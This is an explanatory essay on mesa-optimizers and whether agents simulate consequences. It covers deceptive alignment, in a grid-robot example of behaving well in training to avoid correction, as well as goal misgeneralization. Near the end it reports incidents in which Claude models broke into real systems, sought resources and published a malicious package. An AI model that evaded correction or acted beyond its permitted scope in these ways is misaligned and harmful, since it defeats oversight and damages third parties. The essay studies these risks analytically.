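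It is hard to think of another compact method that would work for every such goal. But a real network only has to do well on the goals people give it, and rules of thumb may cover most of those. For example, choosing the sequence with fewer uncertain steps would often be right. So if a small network chose well between long sequences unlike any in its training, that would be good evidence that it uses a model. The same success from a very large network, on goals close to the ones it trained on, would be much weaker evidence. No one has yet proved how small the network or how unfamiliar the goals would have to be.

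### When the environment changes

The recovery theorem assumes that transition probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover the blocked passage in the two-route maze. An agent could meet every condition of the theorem and still walk into the block. Richens and Everitt (2024) do consider changes of this kind, and prove that adapting to enough changes requires a causal model.

Richens and colleagues combine the two results to show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a lamp lights whenever a door unlocks. Unlocking the door may switch on the lamp, or the lamp may trigger a light sensor that unlocks the door. If the two always change at the same moment, the transition probabilities can be identical in both cases, and an agent can pursue any goal perfectly without knowing which causes the other. If somebody removes the bulb, the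 agent needs to know, because the door will still unlock in the first case but not in the second.

Nayebi proves that even knowing the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes doesn't generally settle what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a red door and a blue door each open on half of all pushes. A hidden switch might unlock both doors at once, or it might always unlock one and lock the other. An agent that has just found the red door stuck can't tell from the two probabilities whether the blue one would have opened. A planner can do without that answer because it compares its actions before taking any of them.

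An agent that succeeds in changed environments could still be using a stored rule for each change, since Richens and Everitt's assumptions also concern what the agent does, not how. Researchers could help settle the matter by combining the recovery algorithm with edits to a network's activity. They could find the activity that seems to represent how often the faulty door opens, edit it to represent 60 percent instead of 30, and run the algorithm again. If the agent consults a stored probability, the edit should move the switch in the door task from 3 to 6 and also make the agent more likely to go through that door on its way to other goals. Changing one line in a table would alter only one choice.

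## Why simulated consequences matter to arguments about dangerous mesa-optimizers

Whether a network consults a stored probability matters more for AI systems that might work against the people who train them than for a network that only pushes doors, where it makes little practical difference. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out the best-known argument about such systems and introduced the term "mesa-optimizer".

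*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system an optimizer if it searches through options, such as plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that earn a high reward. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that also searches, using its own objective.

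A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the training reward. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and all the doors in its mazes are red. A network that searches for routes to red things then gets as much reward as one that searches for routes to doors. Nobody would notice the difference until the agent entered a maze with blue doors and red objects.

The definition doesn't mention a world model. Simulated consequences come in later in the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

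1. The trained system searches over options and scores them by its own objective.
2. If the objective concerns the world, the system has to predict what an option would bring about in order to score it.
3. Predictions that reach far enough ahead reveal useful steps that nobody trained the system to take, such as gaining resources or avoiding correction.
4. If the predictions also cover the system's overseers and its training, it can behave well for strategic reasons until it no longer benefits from doing so.

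### Behaving well to avoid correction

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate strategic good behaviour with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The robot knows that there are five runs, that only the first two count as training, and that training will change its objective to A if it goes to B in either of those two.

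| Training runs | Later runs | Runs that reach B |
|---|---|---|
| B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| A, B | A, A, A | 1 |
| A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

The robot therefore goes to A twice and then to B three times. Whether it behaves well in training depends on how much it values later runs. If it discounted each later run by a factor of 0.6, the three visits to B would be worth 0.36 + 0.216 + 0.13, or about 0.71, at the start. Going to B immediately would be worth 1, so the robot would do that and training would correct it. With a factor of 0.9, the three later visits would be worth about 2.2, so it would wait.

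To make this choice, the robot needs an unusual transition model, because the state includes its own objective. It has to predict that if it goes to B now, it will no longer aim for B afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive alignment. They think a system can only behave this way if its objective extends past changes to its weights, it has some model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

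In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers systems with three properties, two of which involve a world model. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They plan agentically, meaning that they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that some systems would have to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

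Carlsmith's condition comes close to requiring that a system consult a model, since its plans have to be based on one. But the condition is broader than Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The Alignment Newsletter points out that a system can meet it without running a literal planning algorithm, and that human thinking would count. Someone who takes an umbrella because she expects rain is planning in Carlsmith's sense, even if her brain contains no explicit objective that she searches for ways to maximise.

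### When training favours search

Training doesn't always produce a system that searches. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network can learn those rules instead of search. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more useful in varied environments. They explain why with a simple calculation that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies.

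Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. The trained system can supply x bits itself in whatever situation it meets, but producing such a system costs training f(x) bits. Training spreads its remaining bits over all the situations, so each situation gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, and it takes 600 of them to produce a system that can supply 20 bits in each situation by searching. With 10 situations, a system that doesn't search gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits in each, while one that searches gets 400 / 10 + 20 = 60. With 100 situations, the system that searches does better, with 24 bits in each compared with 10.

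Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that each situation needs a completely different policy. Blockhead, the block-stacking program, needed no search because the same few rules worked for every arrangement. A limit on running time also favours answers worked out during training.

### Search that does not concern the world

A system can search without predicting anything about the world. For example, a network could search for proofs in geometry. Its options would be sequences of statements, and its objective would be to find a sequence in which each statement follows from earlier ones and the last is the theorem. The network would need a transition model of sorts to compute which statements a rule of inference produces, but that model would cover only statements and would not represent people, computers or off switches.

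This network meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer but has no reason to acquire a second computer. Extra computing power might help it find a proof sooner, but its objective ranks proofs regardless of how soon the network finds them. A small change to the objective would give the network a reason to acquire the computer. If the objective were to produce a proof as soon as possible, it would concern an event in the world, and a second computer would make that event happen sooner. A network with this new objective might still print the same proofs as the original network for years.

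Even an objective about the world doesn't always require predictions. The model-free agent in the two-route maze scores its turns using stored values. It has no stored value for a new option, so the argument that scoring requires prediction is much stronger for unfamiliar choices than for familiar ones.

### Steering without search

Some systems pursue an outcome without searching for ways to reach it. *Selection vs Control*, Demski's reply to the work on mesa-optimizers, distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process can examine many options, and only its final pick matters, while a controller acts in the world along a single path, where every step matters. A thermostat and a chess program are both controllers, but the chess program chooses each move by running an internal selection process.

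Demski also gives the example of a guided missile, which can use a simple world model to track its target but probably steers by a formula. A boat could meet a ferry in the same way. If the ferry is 300 metres to the north and moving east at 3 metres per second, a boat travelling at 5 metres per second needs an eastward speed of 3 to stay due south of it. That leaves a northward speed of √(5² − 3²) = 4, so the boat meets the ferry after 300 / 4 = 75 seconds. An autopilot that uses this formula predicts where the ferry will be without comparing possible courses.

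The autopilot has a world model and an objective, but it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition. Demski thinks a learned controller might be severely misaligned but wouldn't plan to turn against its overseers.

One of Hubinger's co-authors explained in a comment why the group had focused on selection. A system that selects will still pick an output that scores well on its objective when given a very different input, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The commenter had fairly low confidence in this argument, and added that the damage comes from behaviour. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

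### Harm without simulation

In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett describes a lunar lander that trains on landing pads that are always red and learns a list of reactions. If the red ground is to its left, it fires its right thruster slightly harder than its left. If the red ground is directly below, it reduces both. At a site with a blue pad and a red crater, the lander follows this list and steers competently into the crater, without predicting where any thrust would take it.

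*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar failure in a trained network. The agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by collecting every key and opening chests along the way. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still behaved as though its aim were to collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests.

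*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes levels that show why training may not correct an unintended goal. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests, because every key is useful. Their behavior differs when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, because the agent that values keys makes long detours for ones it can't use.

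A rule such as "go to the nearest key" could produce this behaviour, but so could a search for routes to keys. The experiment doesn't show which the network used. The lander's mechanism is clearer because Barnett specified it, but the lander is imaginary. Together, the two examples make a good case that an agent can competently pursue the wrong thing without simulating anything.

An agent can learn to control resources by habit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, although controlling blocks wasn't their main objective. Hiders that happened to lock a block would have been harder to find, so training could have strengthened the habit without any agent foreseeing the benefit. Similarly, an agent that loses reward only when a camera records its misbehaviour might learn to behave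 well near cameras. This behaviour would look strategic, but the agent might be following a stored rule.

In other cases, a search predicts the consequences during training and the finished agent doesn't repeat the search. Suppose a search finds that a delivery robot makes more deliveries if it takes a corridor where nobody can reach its off switch. A robot running a policy distilled from that search could take the corridor every day without predicting anything. Researchers who examined only the finished robot would find no sign of the predictions that led to this route.

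### Coping with new obstacles

One objection is that systems like the lander would fail too easily to be very dangerous. In the discussion under Barnett's post, Hubinger wrote that a system still seems to need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain. Barnett had argued that an agent's list of reactions could include calls to powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger considered this optimization with an objective that depends on the situation, while Barnett thought that description obscured how the agent works.

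Their disagreement was partly about what a word means. The route subroutine simulates consequences, but only those of taking different roads. It can't predict that disabling an off switch would help the agent reach Paris, because its model doesn't include the switch. The argument about mesa-optimizers therefore depends on what a system's predictions cover as well as whether it makes any.

*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* makes a stronger claim. Gillen once thought that people could safely use language models for very difficult work, because these models didn't seem to choose actions for their outcomes. He now argues that useful superhuman abilities require an algorithm that models why actions lead to outcomes and chooses actions on that basis. He says this is the only way to handle new obstacles and still succeed. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*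 applies similar reasoning to AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer, because such projects involve many new and varied obstacles.

"The only way" is too strong. A thermostat compensates for an open window it wasn't specifically designed to handle, and Blockhead and Brooks's robots also respond to new situations without predicting anything.

Such systems do well when a simple rule covers every case or when mistakes do little harm. An AI system that tried to avoid correction would have neither advantage. If its overseers noticed a failed attempt, they could retrain it or shut it down, so it might get only one chance. Gillen's argument is therefore fairly convincing for systems that evade their overseers in new ways. It is less convincing for harm in general, because a system such as an automatic power grid controller could do serious damage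 with one mistake in an unfamiliar situation, even if it then failed at everything else.

The theorem on short-sighted agents gives this reasoning some support, but no theorem shows that agents with distant goals must simulate consequences to reach them.

### The Sokoban agent as a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their Sokoban network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They base this claim on the network's planning process and on path activations that work somewhat like a value function. Earlier work had argued that transformers internally minimise the error of a linear regression, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't count that as agentic behaviour.

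The network partly fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer. The competition between its routes is a form of search, and the targets that strengthen those routes give the network something like an objective. But the objective isn't entirely explicit, because the path activations leave out the penalty for each step. Researchers could test how explicit it is by editing the channels that mark the targets. If they marked an empty square and the network planned a route to it, the search would depend on a represented goal that they could change.

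The agent more clearly uses predicted consequences, because its routes depend on where pushed boxes will go. Those predictions cover only boxes, walls and floor. The game contains no money or off switch, and the agent sees nothing that could teach it about its overseers or what training does to its weights. The closest it comes to seeking a resource is walking in circles to gain computing time, which it could have learned as a habit because it solved more levels that way.

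The agent's objective also differs only slightly from the training reward. If it takes a route six squares longer than necessary, it loses about 0.6 in reward, at 0.1 per extra step, while finishing a level earns it 10. The agent would be harmless even if it planned perfectly, because it can only move boxes in a game.

The claim that this network is a mesa-optimizer is therefore reasonable on a loose reading of "explicitly represented". It is also a little surprising, because Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, the year Guez and colleagues published this agent's design.

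### Claude and the real internet

The games in these examples limit what an agent can affect. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

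In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected its target to install. The model needed an account to publish the package, and an email address to open the account. Some email providers required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It then found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. This looks very much like backward chaining, in which each obstacle becomes a new subgoal. It also shows a system seeking resources not mentioned in its task.

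Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, researchers edited the record of the incident and had the model continue from the edited version many times. They ran similar tests on two other models. An internal research model had attacked outside systems after its practice target shut down, and had stopped when it recognised a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for its fictional target.

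| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Carried on about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that its surroundings were real | Stopped in every run, compared with 5.5 percent without the edit |
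| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that its surroundings were simulated | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Acted against it in 67 percent of runs, compared with 69 percent before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that forbade access | Acted against it in 23 percent of runs |

The research model's behaviour clearly depended on whether its reasoning described its surroundings as real. Only an unambiguous statement changed Mythos 5's behaviour. At one point, weaker evidence raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent, but didn't deter it. Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was real, and its behaviour depended more on whether it had permission.

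It is therefore hard to say what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic reported in July that the models appeared to attack real systems because they thought the systems were part of the simulation. It later said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but during the incident it explained away or ignored most of it.

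The model acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time in response to an ordinary question, and 27 percent when the question described the answer as private. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into text produced text suggesting the environment was real. Because such tools can produce false statements, Anthropic treats this only as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

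These experiments resemble the test with the red and blue doors, but the researchers edited text instead of internal predictions. The experiments show which statements changed the models' behaviour, but not whether a model worked out what would happen to the people who used the real systems, because a stored rule, "stop if the target is real", could produce the same results as simulating the damage.

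Researchers could test whether the model's decision depends on predicted damage or on a rule against acting on real systems by keeping the target real and changing only the action's consequences. For example, they could tell the model that the software repository holds every new package for inspection and never lets outside systems install a malicious one. If the decision depends on predicted damage, this should make the model more willing to upload the package, whereas a rule against acting on real systems would still stop it.

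Another result suggests that predicted harm wasn't the only influence on whether the model stopped. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when researchers reminded it which systems were part of the exercise immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The rules and the likely harm were the same in both cases, but after the earlier reminder the model had taken more steps along its chosen course.

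The incidents don't fit the argument about strategic good behaviour. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence or evade oversight. A deceptively aligned system would behave well when it thought it was being tested and badly when it thought its actions were real. These models did roughly the reverse, attacking real systems while describing them as parts of an exercise. Their mistake still did harm, so a system isn't necessarily safe just because it isn't scheming.

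It is also hard to test what the models would do when they believe their surroundings are real. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after describing the environment as simulated. They were right, so the results don't show how often they would act the same way on the real internet.

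### Which dangers depend on simulated consequences

For safety, it helps to consider each kind of harm separately. The table covers what a system must do when it acts, whether its world model is inside the network, in its written reasoning or in an outside tool.

| Danger | Does it depend on simulated consequences? |
|---|---|
| Competently pursuing the wrong target, like the lander | No |
| Gaining resources or behaving well near cameras because training rewarded it | No |
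| Carrying out a harmful plan that a search found during training | Only during training |
| Finding a new way to avoid correction that has to work the first time | Very probably, unless the system is lucky |
| Behaving well in training because of what it can do afterwards | Yes |

The last danger depends on simulation because the system behaves well because of a future it predicts. Researchers would have strong evidence of this danger if they found activity representing what training would do to a network's objective, and showed that editing this activity changed how well the network behaved. If careful tests found no such predictions, that would give some reassurance about strategic behaviour in the situations tested, but none about a lander that heads for anything red.
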